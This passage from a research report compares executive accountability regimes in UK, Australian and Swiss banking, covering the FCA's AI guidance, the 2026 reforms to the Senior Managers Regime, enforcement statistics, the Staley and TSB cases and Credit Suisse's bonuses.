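The case is harder if there was no April report. Suppose the model had passed every usual test and failed in a way no bank had seen before. The FCA would have to show what a competent manager would have done differently, even though the industry had not yet agreed on good practice. The novelty of the failure could be a complete defence under the duty of responsibility, whereas it would make no difference under a strict liability rule.

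### What MPs and regulators have said about AI

The House of Commons Treasury Committee addressed this uncertainty in January 2026. The FCA relies on its existing rules, including those on senior managers' accountability, to govern the use of AI. Witnesses called the FCA's approach "reactive" and said it offered little practical clarity, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* reports that the committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

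Holding existing managers responsible for AI has an advantage, because a separate head of AI might give the managers who use the technology an excuse to stop thinking about it. But this approach does not specify how much testing or supervision would be enough.

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and from firms' trials. Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists governance and accountability as one of the guidance's three main subjects. It expects supervisors to look more closely at firms' use of AI and advises firms to have evidence ready. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers also expect enforcement, after the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies.

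David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what regulators expect. Examples do not show managers in advance what minimum standard they must meet, but they can still affect a future case. Once the FCA has described a practice as poor, a manager who follows it will find it harder to claim that nobody knew better.

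On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. So if an AI agent moves a customer's savings into an unsuitable product, the firm cannot hold the agent responsible. A regulator would still have to prove that a particular manager failed to take reasonable steps, which may become harder as agents make more decisions that nobody reviews individually.

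### The 2026 reforms

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms were making thousands of individual certification assessments a year, and that several respondents regarded the certificate itself as a formality. Some firms also said personal accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. The Treasury's remedies mainly address the administrative complaints.

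The regulators made the first changes under their existing powers. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) lists those that took effect on 24 April:

- When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor. Previously it had to obtain approval within that time. The stand-in can continue until the regulator decides.
- Firms have up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, and need to send only the latest version.
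- Criminal record checks last six months instead of three, and firms can issue certificates by email.

On 10 July the regulators removed overlapping certifications, which cut the number of certified roles by about 15%. The FCA also raised several financial thresholds by about 30% to reflect inflation. Non-bank firms above these thresholds face the strictest version of the regime.

The larger changes need an act of Parliament, because the detailed requirements are in legislation. The government would remove the certification regime from statute and let regulators replace it with their own rules. Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The government would also repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities. Firms would no longer have a statutory duty to report breaches of the conduct rules or train staff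 in them, though regulators could impose similar duties. Regulators would have two months instead of three to decide applications.

The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains these changes, entered the House of Lords on 19 May, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. It was still pending in early November, when *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) discussed its likely effects.

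On 22 October, before the bill passed, the regulators proposed rules to accompany it. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the changes would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of their compliance costs under the regime. Firms would still have to check that employees who no longer needed certification were competent and suitable. For most junior staff, firms would report only disciplinary cases that ended in a final written warning or dismissal. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes the rules will take effect in the second half of that year.

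### Whether the reforms weaken personal liability

None of these changes alters the duty of responsibility, the regulators' power to fine and ban, or the bank-failure offence. Managers a firm appoints by notification would have the same duties as those the regulators approve. One of the April changes widens liability slightly by extending the senior manager conduct rules to people who fill a senior post temporarily without approval. One respondent told the PRA that judging a stand-in by the same standard as a permanent manager was unreasonable. The PRA replied that its guidance already takes account of time in the role.

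The higher thresholds narrow the regime for some firms. A large investment manager that drops below them no longer needs a responsibilities map or a senior manager for every area of its business, so it may again be unclear who is responsible for some of its failures. Banks are unaffected because the full regime applies to them whatever the thresholds. The increase only reflects inflation since 2019, so it mostly restores the original coverage.

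Lawyers have warned that notification could let unsuitable people into senior posts, Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports. Such a person would be fully liable after a failure, but vetting by the regulator beforehand might have prevented it. According to EconoTimes, the FCA accepts that reduced oversight could leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and relies on firms' own duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards.

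Those safeguards depend partly on the paperwork that the reforms reduce. If a bank moves responsibility for its AI lending model from one manager to another in February and to a third in May, it can now send the regulators only the May version of the paperwork. This should hinder investigators little, because the bank has to keep a full record and they could still ask for the earlier versions. Much more depends on what the regulators require once the detailed provisions on statements are removed from legislation. If the regulators allow vague statements, they would find it harder to prove that a manager was responsible for the activity that went wrong, even though the manager's legal duty had not changed.

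## What the UK regime has done: cases, surveys and risk data

The FCA and PRA have rarely punished anyone under the Senior Managers Regime, but most firms have told the PRA that the regime improved behaviour. Whether it has made banks safer is much harder to establish, partly because it applied to every UK bank from the same day, leaving no UK banks outside it for comparison.

### Investigations and penalties

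The FCA has released figures on its investigations into senior managers in reply to freedom of information requests. The table combines two of these replies, *Reference Case Number: FOI8715* from 2022 and *Reference Case Number: FOI11771* from November 2024.

| Year | Investigations opened | Investigations closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from March) | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 13 | 5 |
| 2019 | 15 | 2 |
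| 2020 | 15 | 11 |
| 2021 | 14 | 3 |
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 |
| 2024 (to November) | 1 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 52 |

The FCA gave outcomes for 51 closed cases, and in 45 of them it took no formal action. Of the other six, four ended in a fine or public censure, one in a ban or withdrawal of approval, and one in a written undertaking. The 45 include cases the FCA dealt with in other ways, such as through its supervisors, and cases where it lacked evidence.

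These approximate totals imply that 38 cases were still open in November 2024, but the FCA counted 23, so the two replies probably use different definitions. The consultancy Bovill made its own request and learned of only one enforcement action from 64 investigations, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*.

The FCA opened seven more senior manager cases between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them involving chief executives. The law firm Ashurst, which obtained the figures for *A View From The Exchange*, suspects that these people work at smaller firms.

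Penalties are much less common in these cases than in the FCA's enforcement work as a whole. The FCA took action in 42% of the enforcement operations it closed in 2024–25 and 56% of those it closed in 2025–26, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*. For senior managers the figure is six cases out of 51, or 12%. The comparison is rough because one operation can cover several people and firms.

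The chance of an investigation is also small. The regime covered about 49,000 firms by the end of 2019, based on the FCA's 2020 *Freedom of Information* reply. The FCA opened 15 senior manager cases in 2020, or about one for every 3,300 firms. Many of those firms are tiny, so the risk at a large bank is presumably higher.

The FCA's replies do not give the amounts of the fines. The best known, two on Jes Staley of Barclays and one on Carlos Abarca of TSB, total about £1.83 million. In June 2026 the FCA also decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings (Lewis Silkin, *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*, 2026).

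Neither regulator appears to have published a penalty that rests on the duty of responsibility. Staley and Abarca each broke conduct rules that applied to them personally. After Abarca's fine, the law firm Macfarlanes wrote in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that it would be interesting to see whether regulators would hold a senior manager liable for other people's failings. The FCA listed "senior manager failings" as the main issue in only three of the 23 cases open in November 2024.

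No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted for the crime of causing a bank to fail. Prosecutors have had little occasion to bring a case, because few UK banks have failed since 2016. The Bank of England had to sell Silicon Valley Bank's UK subsidiary to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, but the trouble had started at the American parent.

### Jes Staley at Barclays

In June 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior banker it had recently hired. Staley, the chief executive, had worked with the banker before and saw the letters as an unfair personal attack. He asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of them. Colleagues told him to stop because the author might be a whistleblower, but he tried again the next month, wrongly believing he now had clearance. The security staff never identified the author.

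The FCA and PRA jointly fined Staley £642,430 in 2018. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* describes the fine as the only penalty in the regime's first seven years. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have kept out of the matter. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job, but Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000.

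The later case concerned Staley's friendship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship, and in October Staley approved the bank's reply. It said that the two men were not close and had last been in contact well before Staley joined Barclays in December 2015. But they had been in touch within days of the announcement of his appointment in October 2015. In emails Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

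The FCA decided in 2023 to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal and lost in June 2025. The judge, Timothy Herrington, found that Staley had "acted without integrity" in approving the letter, as The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025) reports. The Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92, according to the FCA's final notice (2025). It did so because Barclays had meanwhile decided to withhold deferred shares from him, as Comsure's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban, former CEO of Barclays* (2025) explains.

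Barclays valued the bonus and share awards that Staley lost at £17.8 million, about 16 times the fine. The bank had not yet paid him these awards, and it cancelled them only after the FCA had reached its decision. Almost six years passed between the letter and the final notice.

The two cases show that regulators will pursue the head of a major bank, even over a matter as awkward as a private friendship. But because they concerned how Staley treated a critic and what he told a regulator, they provide little evidence about whether the regime restrains a chief executive who wants to take too much risk with the bank's money.

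### Carlos Abarca and TSB's computer migration

Abarca's case is much closer to a decision to release a new technology. TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's system, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had previously been chief executive of SABIS in Spain.

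TSB planned to move nearly everything in one weekend in November 2017, but the work ran late. Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). The new plan also fell behind, and TSB ran tests in parallel that it had meant to run in sequence. It made the move on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, after which going back was practically impossible.

Customers' data moved successfully, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

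The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA criticised Abarca for relying on SABIS's assurance that the system was ready; it did not expect him to have found the faults himself. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical, and TSB had no contract of its own with any of them.

| What Abarca knew or had received | The step the PRA found missing |
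|---|---|
| Services that moved early, such as the mobile app and cash machines, had faults that testing had missed | A formal reassessment of whether SABIS could run the rest |
| TSB's chief risk officer had warned in October 2017 that the bank could not see all the risks in SABIS's services | Enough evidence that SABIS was testing and controlling its critical suppliers |
| SABIS wrote on 5 April 2018 that it was confident, although some tests were unfinished | An updated letter after the tests finished on 17 April |
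| The critical suppliers had confirmed that they were ready, but all except one listed unfinished tasks or tests | A further formal confirmation, and a check that SABIS had questioned what the suppliers told it |

SABIS had asked the critical suppliers for their confirmations on 4 April and had three by the next day. On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for TSB's board that covered SABIS's readiness in one paragraph. It ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received it with a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but their papers did not include SABIS's letter.

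The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB followed its rules on outsourcing, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his £777,357 income for the year, or £116,600, then took off 30% because he settled early, which reduced it to £81,620, less than six weeks' pay.

TSB itself paid a joint fine of £48.65 million to the PRA and FCA. It also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The two payments total almost exactly 1,000 times Abarca's fine. TSB put its total costs from the failure in 2018 at £330 million, about 4,000 times Abarca's fine.

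The gap is this wide because the PRA, like the FCA, starts with a percentage of the manager's income, and the size of the harm affects only the percentage it chooses. A fine this size would add almost nothing to the expected penalty in the deterrence model, so any deterrence would have to come mainly from five years under investigation and the damage to the manager's career.

### What firms told the regulators

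The most thorough review so far is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers and received 120 replies. 94% of senior managers and 96% of the teams that administer the regime said it had meaningfully changed behaviour in the industry for the better.

Senior managers were a little less positive about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, with 83% reporting an improvement and 14% no change.

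The PRA itself urged caution about its survey of firms it regulates. A firm has little to gain from telling its supervisor that a flagship policy has failed. Lindsay Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates.

In a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, 58% of bank employees agreed in 2016 that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019 the figure was 66%. This is better evidence than the PRA's survey because bank employees have less reason to flatter the regulator, but it still measures opinion. Over time, the Board also surveyed a wider group of employees, and it had no comparison group outside the regime.

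The government sought views again in 2023. When it consulted on reforms in July 2025, it recalled that the Chancellor had credited the regime in November 2024 with a key role in improving standards but had acknowledged its administrative cost. The consultation received 58 responses, mostly from firms and trade associations, which would benefit from lighter rules. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, the Treasury concluded that several statutory requirements brought no additional improvement in governance or conduct. It based this on respondents' experience and did not measure conduct at firms.

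Evidence on recruitment is equally weak. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made it hard to fill senior posts, though a few struggled to recruit heads of operations and chief risk officers. This is compatible with firms' complaints to the Treasury about losing candidates from abroad, because those firms were answering a question about international recruitment. The PRA examined whether outsiders were turning down senior posts but had too little data to tell.

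### What the PRA could count

The PRA also had some records of what firms did, which were less encouraging than the survey. Firms must notify regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In the four and a half years to October 2020, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts. The PRA considered this number modest. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to report them. The PRA recommended clearer guidance on when to report.

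Pay data were also inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 risk events that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent, because bonus rules had already required firms to adjust pay for poor performance.

In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications to have people approved for senior posts and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, because firms could withdraw an application before the PRA made its decision. Some of the withdrawals probably kept unsuitable people out of these posts, but others may have had nothing to do with the candidate's fitness.

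### Why an effect on risk is hard to isolate

None of these figures measures whether banks took less risk. The PRA's evaluation covered governance and behaviour but did not estimate the regime's effect on losses or failures.

Such an estimate would be difficult because the regime began at every UK bank in March 2016, which left no UK banks for comparison. Foreign banks are a poor substitute because British banks' risk could have changed for other reasons. Longer bonus deferral began in the UK that same year, capital requirements were rising, large banks were preparing to separate their retail business from investment banking, and the UK voted in June to leave the European Union.

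The regime reached insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Comparing firms that joined early with firms that joined late would be difficult, because insurers already followed similar rules before they joined, as the PRA notes, and the pandemic disrupted every firm's results three months after the final extension.

Serious failures are also too rare to show much about whether the regime prevents them. Suppose the UK has 20 large banks and the regime halves each one's yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters falls from four to two. That would be a large benefit, but a researcher who saw two disasters instead of four could not rule out luck.

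The FCA's higher thresholds for non-bank firms, in force since July 2026, may provide a better test. Some investment managers fell just below them and others stayed just above. If the two groups' complaints and rule breaches diverge over the next few years, the strict version of the regime probably made a difference, though the result might not apply to banks.

### More care or a weak threat

According to Latham & Watkins, the regulators have acknowledged that the regime works better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. On this view, penalties are few because managers now take more care. A sceptic would attribute the low number to regulators seldom pursuing anyone, and would add that managers know this.

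A large share of cases end without action. This could be because managers were careful and can show that they took reasonable steps, or because they were careless but the FCA cannot prove what happened.

New cases fell from 11 in 2023 to one in most of 2024, then rose to seven in the following nine months. Managers cannot have become more careful and then less careful that quickly. The FCA's priorities changed because it was clearing a backlog. Ashurst found that the FCA cut its open cases from 591 in 2023 to 376 in July 2025. The number of investigations therefore mostly reflects how many cases the FCA chooses to take on, so a low number is not evidence of careful management.

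Enforcement is slow. The 101 investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average. That weakens deterrence for managers who expect to have moved on by then, although five years under suspicion is itself a punishment, even for people who did nothing wrong.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often firms have serious failures and what happens to the responsible manager each time. If managers have become more careful, failures should be rarer, and investigators should usually find that the manager had asked the right questions. If the threat is weak, failures should be about as common as before, with regulators fining firms but taking no action against careless managers. The FCA and PRA could supply much of this information by publishing, for every firm they fine, whether they investigated the senior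 manager in charge and why they closed the case.

Independent reviewers could also take a random sample of product launches or system changes, including ones that went well, and check how often the senior manager had followed up a warning. They could then compare decisions from before and after a firm joined the regime.

The regime may also change behaviour without many penalties. After important meetings, PRA supervisors increasingly ask a firm to name the senior manager who will fix a problem. In an internal 2019 survey, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A manager named in a supervisor's letter has a reason to act even if a fine is very unlikely. This would explain why firms reported better behaviour while regulators punished almost nobody, and it would mean that the regime depends on supervisors continuing to ask who is responsible.

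### Defensive record-keeping

Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some of them blamed uncertainty about how much documentation regulators expected. A manager who may have to justify a decision to an investigator five years later has a reason to commission another report or copy in another committee. In the 2025 consultation, firms also told the Treasury that updating statements of responsibilities for minor changes, such as a temporary delegation, took effort without making anyone more accountable.

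The PRA replies that statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps are part of how a firm governs itself, and it expects firms to use them to review who does what. Some respondents to the Treasury agreed that the statements keep responsibilities clear. Records also help the next person in the job. In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between managers, the highest figure among the 11 areas it covered.

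TSB's migration suggests that both sides are partly right. The bank had a 972-page memorandum, an electronic archive of evidence and more than 40 reports from outside consultants. The heads of its business areas had signed statements that they were ready, identical except for the extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. SABIS had admitted in its letter that some tests were unfinished, but the letter was in the archive, where the directors were unlikely to see it. A one-page note asking SABIS which tests remained, with the answer attached, would have been more useful to the board than most of that paperwork, and better evidence for Abarca's defence.

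## Australia's accountability law and Switzerland after Credit Suisse

The UK regime makes named managers accountable and allows fines and bans, while separate rules cover deferred pay. Australia put all of these into one law, except for most personal fines. Switzerland had no such law when Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023, although the bank had deferred a great deal of its employees' pay.

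### Duties and pay cuts in Australia

Australia's first accountability law for bank executives, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, took effect at the largest banks in July 2018 and at the others a year later. A public inquiry under Kenneth Hayne, a former judge, then recommended extending the regime to insurers and pension funds. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it and has applied to banks since 15 March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since 15 March 2025, according to *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)*, from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). APRA supervises the financial safety of these firms and runs the regime jointly with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises their conduct.

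Each firm must nominate its directors and most senior executives as accountable persons, so that somebody answers for every part of the business. The firm judges whether they are suitable and registers them with the regulators, who have no veto. Larger firms must also submit a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map of how these fit together (ASIC and APRA, *Financial Accountability Regime*, 2026).

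The *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* requires accountable persons to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law by the firm and anything likely to damage its prudential standing, which broadly means its financial soundness. The second duty goes further than the UK's duty of responsibility, which applies only if the firm has broken a rule. An Australian executive who carelessly approved a lawful bet that endangered the bank could be in breach. Good risk controls, sensible delegation and prompt action on problems would give an executive a strong defence.

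The main penalty for an executive is lost pay. According to Grant Thornton's *Unpacking the FAR Bill 2023*, a firm must defer at least 40% of each accountable person's variable pay for at least four years and reduce it in proportion to any breach of duty. The firm must also tell the regulator and make sure the executive does not receive the lost money in some other form, according to HSF Kramer's *FAR changes to rem structures*. A firm that ignores these rules faces penalties. ASIC and APRA can also disqualify an executive who breaches a duty from serving as an accountable person.

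UK banks have more discretion than Australian firms, because after a risk event they only have to consider cutting a responsible manager's bonus. But an Australian firm has to make a cut only if it concludes that its own executive broke a duty.

Suppose an executive receives a bonus of A$1 million every year and the firm holds back A$400,000 of each one for four years, so that A$1.6 million is always unpaid. If a failed bet would cost the executive all of that and a successful one would bring in an extra A$1 million, the deterrence model predicts that the executive would refuse any bet with more than a 38% chance of failing. The threshold was 25% under the UK's 2016 rules and 46% under its 2025 rules. Firms can defer more than the law requires. Money Management's *BEAR's teeth owed to deferred banker remuneration* (2018) reports that Wayne Byres, then APRA's chairman, warned the major banks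 against "defaulting to the minimum".

### The dispute over personal fines

The Australian Treasury's first proposal for the new regime included fines for executives who broke their duties. Scott Morrison's government considered a maximum of A$1.05 million but removed the fines after intense lobbying by banks, according to a press report that the Australian Banking Association reposted. *CHOICE 'shocked' by civil penalty exclusion for execs* (Cormican, 2022) reports that the consumer group CHOICE told a Senate committee that obligations without consequences were "worthless". CHOICE also argued that the fines would have matched those in other financial laws.

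The fines returned briefly under the next government, which needed the Greens' support in the Senate. On 24 November 2022, the Australian Greens announced a deal for fines of up to A$1.1 million (*Greens Secure Million-Dollar Fines for Bankers*). The Senate put off the vote planned for the next day (McInnes, Wood and colleagues, 2022, *Financial Accountability Regime delayed as the Government reconsiders civil penalties for individuals*). The government soon abandoned the deal, after bank and pension fund executives complained that it had not consulted them (Insurance News, *FAR bill hits snag over civil penalties measures*).

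The Greens proposed the fines again in 2023, but the House of Representatives rejected them. Insurance News reports that Senator Tim Ayres replied for the government that the bill already contained effective measures: disqualification, loss of deferred bonuses, and civil penalties for executives who assist in a firm's breach. Mallesons' *How FAR we have come* (2023) records that Parliament passed the Act that September without the fines.

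The penalty for assisting covers only people who knowingly take part in a breach, so an executive who carelessly fails to notice one would escape it. Greens senators objected to the bill on similar grounds, saying the regime was supposed to demand more of executives than avoiding deliberate misconduct, which other laws already punished.

The fine would have mattered less to a highly paid executive than the dispute suggests, since the executive in the example could already lose A$1.6 million. It would have mattered more to directors who receive only a fixed fee and to executives who had already collected their deferred pay. A regulator could also have asked a court to impose the fine when the employer preferred to protect the executive.

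In December 2019 APRA began investigating whether Westpac and its executives had broken the 2018 law, after another agency accused the bank of more than 23 million breaches of money-laundering rules. Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion for the breaches, but APRA closed its investigation in March 2021 without acting against anyone under the accountability regime. Much of the conduct dated from before the regime began.

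The largest banks came under the law a year before the others, so researchers can compare the two groups. But the Hayne inquiry was publicly questioning the big banks that same year, which may have made them more careful regardless of the law.

The regulators have since begun to reduce the paperwork. In June 2026 they announced that firms would no longer have to assign a prescribed list of key functions to accountable persons and record them in the register, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime* (2026). The executives' duties stay the same, as in the UK reforms.

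### Credit Suisse's losses and its bonuses

In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, attributes Credit Suisse's decline over several years to the bank's failure to carry out its strategy consistently, repeated scandals and serious weaknesses in risk management. In 2021 the bank lost about $5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, defaulted. The bank's fines, settlements and damages between 2010 and 2022 came to about CHF 15 billion, according to FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, in *Fines, accountability regime and enforcement transparency* (2026).

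Credit Suisse lost CHF 7.3 billion in 2022. By mid-March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so fast that the bank was close to insolvency, although it met its capital and liquidity requirements. On 19 March the authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over. The government guaranteed CHF 100 billion of central bank loans to Credit Suisse and agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on the assets it took over, as Markets Media's *Swiss Government Cuts Credit Suisse Bonuses* (2023) reports.

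FINMA found that Credit Suisse's bonuses had remained high even in years of large losses, and that shareholders had made little use of their power to influence pay. Under pressure from FINMA, the bank cut its planned bonus pool for 2021 from CHF 2.5 billion to CHF 2 billion, and its pool for 2022 from CHF 1.75 billion to CHF 1 billion, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse*. The bank called the CHF 1 billion the "absolute minimum" it needed to protect the business.

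Some of this money was deferred pay that employees had still not received in 2023. It had been worth CHF 2.76 billion when the bank awarded it, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS* (2024). By the time the government intervened, its value had fallen by 77% to CHF 635 million, mainly because the share price had collapsed.

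Employees lost another CHF 356 million on bonuses awarded as AT1 instruments, a type of debt that a bank's regulator can write off in a crisis. These instruments are much like the loss-absorbing bonus debt that Angeli and Gitay said banks rarely used. FINMA had ordered the bank to write off all its AT1 debt, about CHF 16.5 billion. A court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off had no legal basis (Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse bond write-down had no legal basis*). The case was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

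### What the government cancelled

Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act requires the government to take measures on pay when a systemically important bank receives state aid. In May 2023 the finance ministry cancelled all outstanding bonuses of Credit Suisse's executive board, half of those one level below and a quarter of those two levels below. The order affected just over 1,000 people and saved CHF 62 million, about a tenth of the remaining deferred pay. The ministry spared other staff because it feared the best of them would leave.

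Twelve managers challenged the order, none of them from the executive board. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in 2025. It held that Article 10a allowed only temporary measures while the aid lasted, and all the aid had ended by August 2023. In its summary, *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025), the court noted that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve caused excessive risks. The court did not treat this as decisive, because Article 10a was not a punishment for misconduct.

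The Federal Supreme Court reversed the decision in a judgment published on 15 October 2026. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) reports that the court found Article 10a to be a sufficient legal basis for the cuts. In the court's view, public money should not pay for bonuses from the years in which the crisis developed, even though the bank later repaid the liquidity aid.

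Because Article 10a has an automatic trigger, the government could act within about two months without investigating 1,000 people. But careful managers lost as large a share of their bonuses as careless ones of the same rank.

Under Article 10a, the government could order the bank to examine whether it could recover bonuses that executives had already received, but could not recover them itself. The finance ministry later concluded that a clawback was unlikely to succeed under existing law, according to Swissinfo.

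UBS has tried to recover a different kind of pay, the upfront cash awards Credit Suisse gave its dealmakers to keep them. The awards totalled CHF 1.2 billion, and UBS has sought up to CHF 651 million from hundreds of bankers who left, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UBS Intensifies Cash Clawback From Credit Suisse Defectors* (2023). The first court rulings favoured UBS, though most were not final when World Radio Switzerland published *UBS demands bonuses back from CS staff*.

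| Loss to employees | Amount | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of deferred pay | More than CHF 2 billion | The lower share price |
| AT1 bonuses written off | CHF 356 million | FINMA's write-off of AT1 debt |
| Bonuses cancelled by the government | CHF 62 million | State aid to the bank |
| Cash awards that UBS sought to recover | Up to CHF 651 million | Leaving the bank |

None of these triggers required a finding that the employee had done anything wrong.

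### Why FINMA rarely acted against individuals

Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and listed 382 points that the bank had to address. But from 2012 it completed only three enforcement proceedings against individuals, compared with 11 against the bank.

Amstad attributes this to Swiss law, under which FINMA can penalise someone only after showing that the person's own conduct directly caused a particular breach. Many people contribute to a decision in a large bank, so it is extremely hard to show that one of them was responsible for it or deliberately ignored an obvious risk. The UK's parliamentary commission had found the same problem at HBOS.

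FINMA also cannot fine banks, unlike the regulators in all the countries Switzerland usually compares itself with. It can confiscate profits that a bank or manager made by seriously breaking the rules, but as Amstad points out, Archegos produced no profit to confiscate. American and British authorities fined Credit Suisse $268.5 million and £87 million over Archegos.

FINMA's account is plausible, but the regulator has an obvious reason to emphasise the powers it lacked, because its largest failure left Switzerland with one global bank instead of two.

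### The Swiss proposal

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government published a proposed responsibility regime for banks with at least 250 employees. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), each bank would have to document who is responsible for which decisions, and the bank or FINMA could then act against the responsible manager after a breach. CMS's *Switzerland's too big to fail regulatory package* (2026) describes the regime as modelled on the UK's. Amstad had favoured a leaner version and pointed to Hong Kong's regime, which relies more on principles than on detailed rules.

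The most senior or highly paid managers at systemically important banks would also have to wait for part of their bonuses and could face clawback. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Too-big-to-fail factsheet*, the government rejected a cap on bonuses because research had found that caps raise fixed salaries. FINMA would gain the power to fine institutions and would normally have to inform the public about completed proceedings.

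Suppose a bank lets a client exceed its risk limits and loses billions. The proposal would let FINMA look up who was responsible for the limits, which it now has to reconstruct. FINMA would still have to prove that this person's conduct was connected to the breach, because, as Amstad stresses, the regime would neither reverse the burden of proof nor make managers automatically liable.

The Swiss Bankers Association supports a responsibility regime in principle (*Mammoth project enters next phase*, 2026). But it opposes giving FINMA the power to impose fines, arguing that one authority should not both investigate and punish. Amstad replies that banks could appeal against a fine through two levels of courts. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026, and the changes need Parliament's approval to take effect.

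### Whether such a law would have saved the bank

A responsibility regime might have made it easier for FINMA to hold executives accountable, but it might not have prevented the failure. Credit Suisse's UK subsidiaries had been subject to the Senior Managers Regime since 2016, and the £87 million fine was for their poor management of the risks from Archegos. Naming the responsible managers in London did not prevent one of the group's worst losses. This is weak evidence against such regimes, because the UK rules had much less power over the executives in Zurich who ran the group, and nobody can count the losses that the regime may have prevented.

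Deferred pay did not save Credit Suisse either, though employees had CHF 2.76 billion of it to lose. Much of its value depended on the share price, so employees, like shareholders, stood to gain if risks paid off. The bonuses the bank kept paying in bad years also offset some of their losses on earlier awards.

The new law would not have covered some of the causes of the failure. FINMA lists an inconsistent strategy first among its reasons for the collapse, and Amstad says strategic misjudgements are not supervisory offences. With a responsibility document, FINMA would have known which executives to question about that strategy, but the document would not have made a bad strategy punishable.

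## Criminal liability for technology executives in the UK

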